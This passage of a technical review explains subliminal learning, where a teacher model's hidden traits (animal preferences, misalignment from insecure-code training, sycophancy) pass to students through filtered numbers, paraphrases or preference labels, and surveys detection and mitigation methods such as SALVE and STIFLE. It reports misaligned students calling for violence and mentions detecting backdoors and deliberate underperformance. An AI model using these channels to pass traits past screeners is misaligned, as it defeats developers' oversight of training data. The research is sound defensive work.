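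The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the system prompt, on the rows for ten passes. They asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It named the owl 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Four other animals and five kinds of tree gave similar results. Students showed no comparable shift when their teacher had no system prompt or was prompted to love a different animal, so the cause was not simply training on numbers.

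More harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student in this way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and used it as a teacher. They removed every row containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. An LLM judge still rated almost 10 percent of the students' answers as misaligned, including some that called for violence, compared with less than 1 percent for students of the control teachers.

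In another test, the insecure-code teacher wrote out its reasoning on grade-school maths problems. The researchers dropped rows with wrong answers and rows that GPT-4.1 rated as even slightly suspicious. This removed 56 percent of the misaligned teacher's rows, compared with 12 and 23 percent for two control teachers. Students trained on the remaining rows gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time. The high rejection rate was a warning about the teacher, but a buyer who receives only the remaining rows does not see that rate.

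Cloud and colleagues looked in several ways for hints of owls that the filter had missed. A model asked to classify the rows by hidden trait did no better than chance. Putting the rows into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them produced no preference, even when the prompt held the entire dataset. Training on the same numbers in shuffled order had a much weaker effect. An LLM judge that screens rows also reads them in its prompt, so it would probably find nothing either.

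### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Few developers train a model on lists of random numbers, but many have a teacher model rephrase existing text. The dolphin experiment by Gisler and colleagues is closer to the second practice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and brick walls. GPT-4.1 nano, given a system prompt to love a particular animal, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times under strict instructions to preserve the meaning.

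GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. The keyword filter for dolphins also removed rows containing words such as "sea", "dive" and "sonar". A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rechecked a sample of the paraphrases that had passed and rejected about 2 percent of them. The student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining rows. A control student trained on paraphrases that had gone through the same checks but came from a teacher with no system prompt.

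The researchers also tried sentences that attacked the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". They dropped the animal keyword filter for these sentences because they had to name the animal. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the two students named the animal as their favourite.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
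|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6, not significant | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Hostile sentences did almost nothing to stop the transfer. Frequent mentions of dolphins did not explain it either, because a student of the neutral teacher named dolphins 34.4 percent of the time after training on the hostile sentences, compared with 31.8 percent for the untrained model.

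The results for the other three animals are much weaker. The wolf result (p = 0.026) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. The significance tests also measure variation between questions, not between repeated datasets and training runs. Other researchers have found that the random seed used to generate the data makes a large difference, so the small effects may be partly due to chance.

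Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out small differences in meaning between the two sets of paraphrases, and no human checked fidelity systematically. A few paraphrases softened the hostile sentences. "Brutal predators" became "fierce hunters", and "competing violently" for mates became "passionately vying" for them. Among the dolphin paraphrases that the first judge accepted and the second rejected, the researchers found seven such cases, or 0.3 percent of the accepted sample. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 rows would contain about 30. This is probably too few to explain a rise of 18 points, but both judges could miss a slight difference in tone across thousands of rows.

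The teachers' vocabulary did differ. The eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times and "decide" 29 times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Neither word is obviously connected to eagles. But the training set held about ten paraphrases of each sentence, so a single source sentence could account for many of the uses, and the researchers did not test the counts for statistical significance.

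### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that imitation pulls a student towards its teacher when both start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose that the shared weights are θ₀ and that one small training step gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's weights are then θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction of the step and ε is its size. For an input x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJ(x)d. If the student now takes a step to reduce the squared difference, its direction is

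s = 2ε × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

and its overlap with the teacher's direction is

s · d = 2ε × average of |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so to this order of approximation the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but not away. If the overlap is above zero and ε is small enough, the student also improves on the objective that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the inputs are about. The full proof also covers cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training language models.

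The calculation also shows why the starting weights matter. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait. Training the student to imitate the teacher then mostly removes those differences, and the trait adds only a small correction.

The theorem holds for any inputs, which implies that asking the teacher about safer subjects would not help. It doesn't cover filters that select rows by what the teacher wrote, and it assumes one training step on the teacher's full probabilities instead of many steps on sampled text. It also gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so a student can move towards an owl-loving teacher and still never name an owl.

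Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. They added 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher on digits using only the ordinary outputs. They then trained the student to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student became good at recognising digits without training on any, but only if it had started with the teacher's weights or had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher.

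### Which tokens carry the trait

The theorem doesn't identify which parts of the rows carry the trait. One proposal, token entanglement, is that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises that of certain unrelated tokens, such as "087". A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it can't represent every token independently. A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to say "owl".

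Entangled numbers are not the whole explanation, so a screener could not count on stopping the trait by deleting them. The shuffling experiment kept all the numbers and still lost most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the trait passed to students trained only on tokens without this entanglement. The paper adds that a student with an acquired love of cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal. A student that had merely become more likely to say "cat" should give that answer more often.

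Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare points in a row where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Suppose a teacher could continue a sequence almost equally well with 412 or 417, and the owl prompt makes it choose 417. The number has nothing to do with owls and may be common in every dataset, but at that point in the sequence it carries information about the teacher. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded these tokens from training.

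This account predicts that removing a small part of the data can be enough to stop the trait from passing, if the screener knows which part. But finding the divergence tokens requires the original model and a guess at which preferences to compare. A screener who has only the text can't tell an ordinary 417 from a revealing one, and a keyword filter would have to ban the number everywhere.

### A direction inside the model

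Divergence tokens help explain where the trait lies in the data, but not how training on that data makes a student prefer cats. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards some behaviour when added to the activations.

Let h be the activations just before the model starts its reply. The team defined one vector for the teacher's system prompt and one for the student's training:

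v_teacher = average of [h(with the trait prompt) − h(with a neutral prompt)]

v_student = average of [h(after training) − h(before training)], with a neutral prompt both times

The average covers many requests for numbers. During training on the teacher's rows, a student's activations shifted more and more in the direction of v_teacher. For a student that trained on rows from a neutral teacher, the similarity between the shift and v_teacher stayed at about 0.1.

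Similarity alone doesn't prove that the vectors cause the transfer, so the team added each vector to a model without the trait to test whether it was sufficient, and removed it from a model with the trait to test whether it was necessary. They added or removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its rows, then trained a student on those rows.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it |
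|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Students acquired the trait although the teacher had no trait prompt | Students acquired almost none of the trait although the teacher had the trait prompt |
| Student's | The untrained model showed the trait much more often | The trained student lost more than half of its trait behaviour |

In the study's main model, the open Qwen2.5-7B, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the love of cats, and removing the vector did not fully eliminate it. Blank and colleagues therefore describe the vector as the main cause but not the only one.

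The theory also predicts which traits will pass. For 16 animals, the team measured how well the teacher's vector could make an untrained model name the animal, and separately how often a trained student named it. The two were strongly correlated (0.75) in Qwen. Neither the vector nor the training worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. For peacocks, the vector worked, and the student had learned the preference after ten passes over the data, though not after two.

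Even a random vector left a trace in the rows, and the student learned to reproduce it, though the vector had no meaning and gave the student no recognisable trait. This suggests why filtering by meaning fails. A vector for "loves owls" makes the teacher mention owls and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. The filter removes the mentions of owls, but the student can recover the vector from the shifted numbers. On this view, deleting rows leaves the student less evidence of the vector, but the remaining rows still carry some.

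Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, support one part of this theory and dispute another. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. If the trait were carried by meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives, the noise should have weakened them and made the shift smaller. The result is good evidence that accidental links inside the model matter, though the noise could also have changed how readily the students learned.

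Researchers disagree about what the student learns. When Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector. When they used a system prompt, as in the owl experiment, they found no such vector in the student, even though its preference had shifted at least as much. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the system prompt. This difference would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's rows. The two teams mostly used different models, so the answer may also vary between models.

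### The student's base model

A teacher usually has to share its starting weights with the student. Cloud and colleagues tested several pairs of models, using only animal preferences that each model could pass to a copy of itself. Preferences did not pass reliably between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share the same initial weights according to an OpenAI developer. Blank and colleagues found a matching pattern in the activations. Steering a model with its own vector made its own trait-bearing rows more predictable, but the vector from OLMo 3 made Qwen's number sequences harder for OLMo to predict.

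Choosing a student from a different model family than the teacher's is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that traits won't transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that preferences transferred weakly through number data between different base models, and they say that Schrodi and colleagues found this too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that broad natural-language data can carry a sentiment across model families, and that none of the data-level defences they tested consistently stopped it.

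Feng and colleagues report that later investigations found slight traces of the sentiment in those natural-language rows, which human readers and LLM judges can often identify. Such traces would explain the transfer between families, since word meanings are shared across models. The finding also makes it harder to be sure that the dolphin paraphrases leaked no meaning. A useful check would be to train a student from another family on them, because a strong preference for dolphins in that student would suggest that some meaning had leaked.

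### Prompts and traits

The same training rows can have very different effects depending on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, using three system prompts: Qwen's default, which introduces the model as Qwen, one that introduces it as ChatGPT, and an empty one. They then asked the students for their favourite animal under each prompt. The table shows how often the students named the wolf.

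| System prompt in training | Asked under the Qwen prompt | Asked under the ChatGPT prompt | Asked under an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 97.9% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 18.0% | 19.9% |

The fairest comparison is between students in the same column, because the prompt used during questioning affects the answer regardless of training. In each column, the student trained under that column's prompt named the wolf most often. The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt appeared not to have the trait when questioned under the Qwen prompt, but it named the wolf almost every time when questioned under the ChatGPT prompt.

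Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's name in the prompt. When they applied the student's learned changes only at the word "Qwen", the student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles, but it kept very little when they applied the changes everywhere else. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. That fragility is only partly reassuring for a screener, since most developers use the same standard prompt in training and use.

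Transfer varies just as much between traits, and reports about the same model also differ. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B passed on a preference for cats and eagles to its students, but not for kangaroos or leopards. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named their prompted teacher's preferred animal almost 100 percent of the time. Failing to find transfer with one trait and one training recipe is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

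### A trait in the choice of rows

The biased model doesn't even have to write the data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each request. Another copy of Qwen acted as judge. For each sequence c, the researchers calculated how much a system prompt to love some animal raised the judge's log-probability:

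score = log p(c, with the trait prompt) − log p(c, with a neutral prompt)

They labelled the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They then trained the neutral student model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. When the judge favoured cats, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. Swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9 points, which is strong evidence that the labels caused the change.

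Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per pair. That is right for the label alone, but the judge also chose which two of the five sequences to keep. There are 20 ways to choose a preferred and a rejected sequence from five, so each pair could carry up to 4.3 bits. The effect was weakest for pandas. Most of the work also assumes access to the judge's exact probabilities, but a developer who simply prompts a judge for its verdict doesn't use them.

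Selecting rows can also pass a trait between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs selected from an existing preference dataset made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned. A record of which model wrote each row would not show this, so the developer also needs to record which model ranked or selected the rows.

### How the student trains

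Developers often use regularisation, a set of methods for keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. Feng and colleagues found that it increased subliminal learning, even though it limits how far the student can move.

Much of their evidence concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix instead of changing the large matrix freely. The thin matrices' shared dimension, the rank, limits the number of directions in which the weights can change. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student that could change all of its weights freely.

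Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Neither they nor Blank and colleagues found any transfer when all the weights could change. Nief and colleagues therefore claimed in their title that the whole effect is an artifact of LoRA. But they had used one learning rate, or step size, for every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced their result, then tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The peak disappeared, and the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer in students that still wrote coherent text, so the 87 percent is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

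Other forms of regularisation had a similar effect. With 10,000 rows, a student with a rank of 256 barely acquired the preference, but penalising large weight changes made the preference at least as strong as in an unpenalised student with a rank of 8. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a hidden preference is a simple change that explains many rows at once, and that a restricted student has to find this change because it has less freedom to memorise the rows. More complex traits may need higher ranks.

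More data also makes memorising harder. With 500,000 different rows, students acquired a strong preference for cats at every LoRA rank tested. So did the student that could change all of its weights, so subliminal learning does not require LoRA. Repeating 10,000 rows 40 times was not a substitute for new rows. Blank and colleagues had been unable to achieve transfer with plain gradient descent, but it occurred with enough different rows and a much higher learning rate.

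A small trial can therefore be misleading. A developer who trains a student model on 10,000 rows and finds no new preference may still get one after training on half a million rows from the same teacher. Asking the student to name its favourite animal can also miss the preference. Many of Feng's student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal when asked about something else.

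## Testing the whole dataset for a hidden trait

A single row from a biased teacher model contains almost no evidence of the bias, but ten thousand rows together may contain plenty. How a screener can combine this evidence depends mainly on whether they already suspect a particular trait.

### Checking a suspicion

If a teacher wrote its rows under a prompt to love owls, the same model should find those rows slightly more probable with that prompt than without it. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, turn this into a test. For each row they calculate

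w = log p(response | prompt, trait sentence) − log p(response | prompt)

and then average w over the dataset. Magistrali and colleagues used almost the same difference to choose rows that would carry a preference.

Adding any sentence to a prompt changes the probabilities a little, so a positive average proves nothing by itself. Cho and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 control sentences that have the same grammatical form but a neutral meaning. For "You love owls", a control might be "You love gravel". They flag the dataset if

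z = (mean w for the trait sentence − average of the control means) / standard deviation of the control means

is greater than 3. A clean dataset should reach that value by chance less than once in 200 tests, provided that the control means follow a normal distribution. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. With so few neutral datasets, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

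The screener needs a model from the teacher's own family, because a model from another family gives inflated scores and flags neutral data. The screener also has to guess the trait. Each guess adds a chance of a false alarm, so a long list of guesses requires a higher threshold.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

A screener can search for the prompt that makes the data most probable instead of guessing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* explains why this search should lead to the teacher's prompt and presents a search method called SALVE (search-aided latent verbalization).

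Suppose that the teacher answered prompts x with responses y under an unknown system prompt s\*. The expected loss of a candidate system prompt s is the average NLL of those responses:

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)]

Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, s\*) inside the average gives

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s\*)] + E[log (p(y | x, s\*) / p(y | x, s))]

Because the teacher drew y from p(y | x, s\*), the expected loss of a candidate prompt s is the entropy of the teacher's responses plus the KL divergence between the response distributions under the true prompt s\* and under s. The entropy is the same for every candidate. The divergence is never negative and is zero when s = s\*, so no prompt can have a lower expected loss than the true one. The paper adds that the minimum is almost certainly unique, since two different prompts practically never give a model exactly the same output probabilities.

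This result concerns the expected loss, whereas a real dataset is a finite sample that someone has usually filtered. It also assumes that the screener has the teacher's model and that a prompt caused the trait. And it doesn't provide a way to find the prompt with the lowest expected loss among an enormous number of possible prompts. The search doesn't have to find the exact wording, though, because a prompt with nearly the same meaning should fit nearly as well and will still identify the trait.

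SALVE makes the search manageable by starting with a soft prompt. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and a soft prompt is a series of such lists, in this case 128, that need not match any real tokens. The numbers can change gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them to lower the loss on the dataset while the model's weights stay fixed.

Nobody can read a soft prompt, so the next step is to have the model put it into words. With the soft prompt in the place of the system prompt, SALVE asks the model to reply with its system prompt and nothing else. The model often gives a useful answer, but sometimes it falls back on a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" or just repeats the request. SALVE therefore builds the answer sentence by sentence, using a beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once:

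1. The model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, which are empty at the start.
2. The program uses each of the 64 extended prompts as an ordinary system prompt and measures the loss on a fixed batch of 256 rows.
3. It keeps the four prompts with the lowest loss and goes back to the first step, for 12 rounds in all.

It then returns the prompt with the lowest loss from any round. The search works because the loss of a prompt's opening sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt.

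The main test used number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with 10,000 rows per animal and five runs on each dataset.

| System prompt | NLL of the data | Runs in which the prompt named the animal | How often the model named the animal under this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| Recovered by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
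| Recovered by LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Recovered by GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Recovered by OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in NLL between using no prompt and using the true one. One of them described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". LARGO, an earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words, was the only other distinct method that named the animal. Seven methods never did. One of these, GBDA, fitted the data almost as well as LARGO, but its prompts were gibberish. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a readable prompt, and asking the model for a description seems to be what makes the result readable. The beam search mattered less here. A simpler version of SALVE, which wrote many complete prompts and kept the best, also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, though the beam search found more readable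 prompts in harder cases.

In OPRO, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset and proposed prompts, but these prompts fitted the data worse than no prompt. This agrees with earlier evidence that a judge can't find the trait by reading the rows.

Real training sets mix rows from many sources. To imitate this, the researchers replaced varying shares of the 10,000 rows with random numbers or numbers from a neutral teacher. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution where students began to acquire the preference. Eagles were an exception, because the students tended to answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal.

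SALVE also found traits in data that students failed to learn from. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B students barely changed after training on their own teachers' number sequences, but SALVE reliably recovered the animal from the same rows. The researchers suspected that the usual training method was the cause, so they tested two changes separately. One added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during training and questioning. The other trained only the matrix that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Each change produced the animal preference, even in the Llama students.

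The method was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but rejected it for a more general one that fitted better. The method also had mixed success with preference data selected to make students sycophantic or misaligned. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an LLM auditor could often guess the trait, while randomly selected data almost always produced generic prompts. But one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data was only a claim that a friend had the best movie for the user, and another included unrelated text about carbohydrates.

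A single prompt can describe only the strongest effects of a dataset. For a set of cooking conversations, the best-fitting prompt would probably describe a cook, even if the teacher had also passed on other traits. The researchers suggest splitting such a dataset into parts and recovering a prompt for each. They tested SALVE only on datasets built to carry a trait, so its recall on ordinary training data is unknown.

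### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

A developer who has several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task, can look for an effect that they all share. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, do this with a method called STIFLE (shared trait identification from learned ensembles). They train the same base model separately on each of m datasets and record how its weights change. If Δⱼ is the change caused by dataset j, they calculate

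mean update: Δ̄ = (1/m) Σ Δⱼ

scatter matrix: S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

trait direction: û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

The mean update contains the trait, but it also contains everything useful that the student learned, which is usually much larger. The scatter matrix measures how much the updates differ in each direction. Multiplying the mean update by the inverse of this matrix shrinks its components in directions where the updates differ a lot and enlarges those in directions where they agree.

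For example, suppose three datasets each move a student along two perpendicular directions, one for a capability and one for a trait. The student moves 2, 10 and 6 along the capability direction, because the tasks need the capability to different degrees, and 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8 along the trait direction. The means are 6 and 1, so the mean update points mostly towards the capability. The variances are about 10.7 and 0.02, and the two sets of changes are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. This gives 0.56 for the capability and 50 for the trait, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

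With about 20 million trainable weights, S would have 400 trillion entries. But S is a sum of only m simple terms, so the Woodbury identity, an algebraic shortcut, reduces inverting it to inverting an m-by-m matrix.

Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate lies close to the trait under several assumptions:

- The trait pushes every update the same way, and its strength varies much less, relative to its average, than that of any capability the tasks share.
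- The trait isn't stronger in the datasets that use a capability more.
- The tasks differ enough that the parts of the updates specific to each task cancel out on average.

The proof also allows at most m − 2 directions of shared capability, which is seven for nine datasets, and real tasks may well share more. A trait that the teacher shows only in response to a trigger could violate the first assumption, and Egan and colleagues leave such traits for later work.

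The tests covered nine animal preferences and ten tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The tasks included number sequences, code, maths, common-sense reasoning, news summaries, and lists of names, colours and minerals. The lists of names show how easily a trait can affect data that seems unrelated to it. The teacher with the lion preference favoured names such as Lionel and Leo, and an LLM judge removed 78 percent of its rows that had passed the format check. The judge also removed rows for containing "Alison" and "Lyle", so many of the rejections were probably false alarms.

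For each task, the researchers estimated the trait direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on that task. In every case, some strength of removal eliminated the preference without harming task performance where they measured it. They measured accuracy on the two reasoning tasks and only format-following on the lists, and they did not measure performance on code.

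Removing the direction doesn't tell the developer what the trait is. To find out, Egan and colleagues varied a number α in

new weights = base weights + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

where α = 0 leaves the student unchanged and α = 1 removes the direction completely. Between about 5 and 8, the student named the animal even in answer to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. At higher values it produced nonsense. The researchers call this amplifying the trait, but any α above 1 pushes the student backwards along the direction, so it isn't obvious why it should bring up the animal at all.

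The formula returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a trait, and the direction may represent anything the teacher does consistently, such as writing short answers. Egan and colleagues so describe the method as a way to find a direction worth inspecting. They tested it only on teachers with a known preference, so the experiments don't provide a false positive rate. A developer could estimate one by applying the method to datasets from neutral teachers.

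### Gradients and activations before training

Examining how an untrained student responds to the data would take less compute. Hadley and Gultepe gave the student 512 rows from a biased teacher and 512 from a neutral one, then compared its average activations between the two sets. They also calculated the average gradient for the biased rows, which shows how to change the activations to make those rows more probable.

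When the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, the gradients pointed slightly towards that vector. The pattern was clear in Gemma 2B and weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations showed nothing. When the preference came from a system prompt, neither the gradients nor the activations showed anything useful in either model.

Even the positive result would be of limited use, because Hadley and Gultepe recognised the signal by comparing it with animal vectors they already had. The words most closely associated with the gradients did not include the animal. The test failed with prompted teachers, but their data may still contain the information, since SALVE recovered such prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's number sequences. SALVE also uses gradients, but it takes many gradient steps, while Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradients at a single starting point.

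Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, argues that the right test depends on where in the model the trait is transmitted. He studied a score called coverage, the cosine of the angle between the student's first training update and the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Computing the score requires the teacher's weights, but it can be done before the student is trained.

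In a small network for recognising digits, coverage predicted transfer almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.997, meaning it ranked a case with transfer above a case without it 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results for language models were less consistent. Madl made teachers favour a single word, such as "seven", and trained students to match the teachers' probabilities for all the other words. Coverage had an AUROC of 0.94 for Pythia-1B but only 0.49 for a Qwen model.

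Coverage also failed to predict transfer when the student and teacher had different base models. It was then about a quarter as high, which should have meant less transfer, but the student learned the preference just as well. Madl traced this to token entanglement, the kind of link proposed between "owl" and "087". In the output layer, the closest neighbours of "seven" are words such as "eight" and "nine", and other models trained on similar text have similar neighbours.

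Sycophancy was transmitted differently. When Madl removed words of agreement and correction from the training objective, students still acquired about 63 percent of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims. The trait was transmitted mainly through the rest of the network, and coverage was only a weak indicator of it. A low coverage score can therefore mean either that the data are safe or that the trait is transmitted in a way the score doesn't measure.

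Madl concluded in June 2026 that there was no validated way to detect any naturally occurring trait in a dataset before training a model on it. SALVE, which came out later, works before training, but so far only on datasets built for the purpose.

### Training a trial student

The most direct test is to train a student model on the data and see what it has learned. The developer also needs a control student with the same base model, training settings and number of rows. The control's rows should answer the same prompts and pass the same filters, but come from a teacher without the suspected trait. A buyer without access to the teacher can have a trusted model answer the prompts instead, but any difference between the students may then reflect some other difference between the trusted model and the original teacher.

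A developer should compare the student with a second student trained on a neutral teacher's data, as well as with its own untrained version. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that animal preferences can rise, fall or briefly spike even when the training data come from a neutral teacher. The more popular an animal was at the start, the more its probability fluctuated, with a correlation of 0.83 for maths reasoning and 0.87 for number sequences. Because of these fluctuations, the developer should question both students at several points during training.

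The questions should resemble the training rows. In students trained on written reasoning, Egan and colleagues saw little sign of the trait until they asked the students to reason before naming an animal. The system prompt should also be the same in training and questioning, because it strongly affected the preference for wolves in experiments by Nief and colleagues.

Getting enough answers is easy. If the control student names owls 5 percent of the time, about 430 answers from each student give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. But two students trained on clean data will also differ somewhat by chance, and measuring how large such differences usually are requires more students, not just more answers from the same two.

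If the suspect data are clean, a student trained on them is as likely to have the strongest preference as any of K control students trained on separate neutral datasets. Its chance of ranking first is 1/(K + 1), so a false positive rate of 5 percent requires 19 controls. Another design needs only six students instead of 20. It splits the suspect dataset into three samples, trains a student on each, and compares them with three students trained on separate neutral samples. If the two teachers don't differ, the chance that all three suspect students score higher than all three controls is 1 in 20. With four of each, it is 1 in 70.

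A trial on a small part of the data can miss a preference that the full dataset would pass on, so it is worth also training one student on the full dataset if the budget allows. The developer can also train one student under conditions that favour transfer, such as a low LoRA rank or extra tokens in the system prompt. A preference that appears only in that student suggests that the data carry a trait that the planned training may not pass on.

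Searching for many traits at once requires a stricter threshold. Madl compared a student's probabilities for about 50,000 tokens with those of 30 control students. He set the threshold using the most unusual token in each control, to account for the number of comparisons. With a false positive rate of 6.7 percent, the test separated students that favoured a word from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The same scan detected an anomaly in a sycophantic student, but no single token represents sycophancy, and correcting the flagged tokens did not change the behaviour.

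In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for behaviour that nobody has thought to ask about. They train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then search for other prompts on which the two still differ. This method helped reveal backdoors, censorship and deliberate underperformance, which all appear only under particular conditions. It may work less well for a subliminal preference that affects the student's activations on nearly every prompt, because the public model would learn to reproduce that effect too.

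### Remedies and what they cost

Cloud and colleagues found that switching to a different base model often prevents transfer when the student learns from the teacher's text. Switching gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In Madl's experiments, a preference for a word passed from a Pythia teacher to a student based on RedPajama-3B, a separately trained model. The student gave the word an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student that shared the teacher's base. The downside of switching depends on how good the alternative model is.

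Masking, which leaves tokens out of the training objective, works only if the developer masks the right ones. In Madl's student models, masking only the favoured word left its probability at about 0.5. Masking its closest neighbours as well lowered the probability to 0.33 with 5 neighbours, 0.21 with 20 and 0.03 with 100. Masking 100 other tokens of similar frequency had no effect. When Madl masked the words on a public list of obscenities, all five that were tested still became far more probable. For sycophancy, masking the neighbours of the agreement words reduced the share that transferred only from 63 to 59 percent.

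If the developer knows the word, editing the output layer is more precise. Madl removed what the word's entry shared with its neighbours, and the word's probability fell below 0.001. The student's predictions on ordinary text did not get measurably worse, and the student could still learn the word from direct training. Storing the weights in a 16-bit format throughout training also reduced the transfer of word preferences, from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. The more common practice of calculating in 16 bits while keeping the weights in 32 did not help, and neither method stopped sycophancy.

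Altering the prompts is easy but unreliable. Yanagisawa and colleagues reworded the instructions around each maths problem, but not the teacher's answers, using 5,184 versions written by GPT-5. Many students still acquired the trait. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds the prompt that causes the trait to the training rows, so that the student's weights need to change less to fit them. Egan and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the trait. A prompt recovered by SALVE might work and would be worth testing.

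Yanagisawa and colleagues' own remedy, liminal training, requires no knowledge of the trait. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = usual training loss + λ × KL(base model ‖ student)

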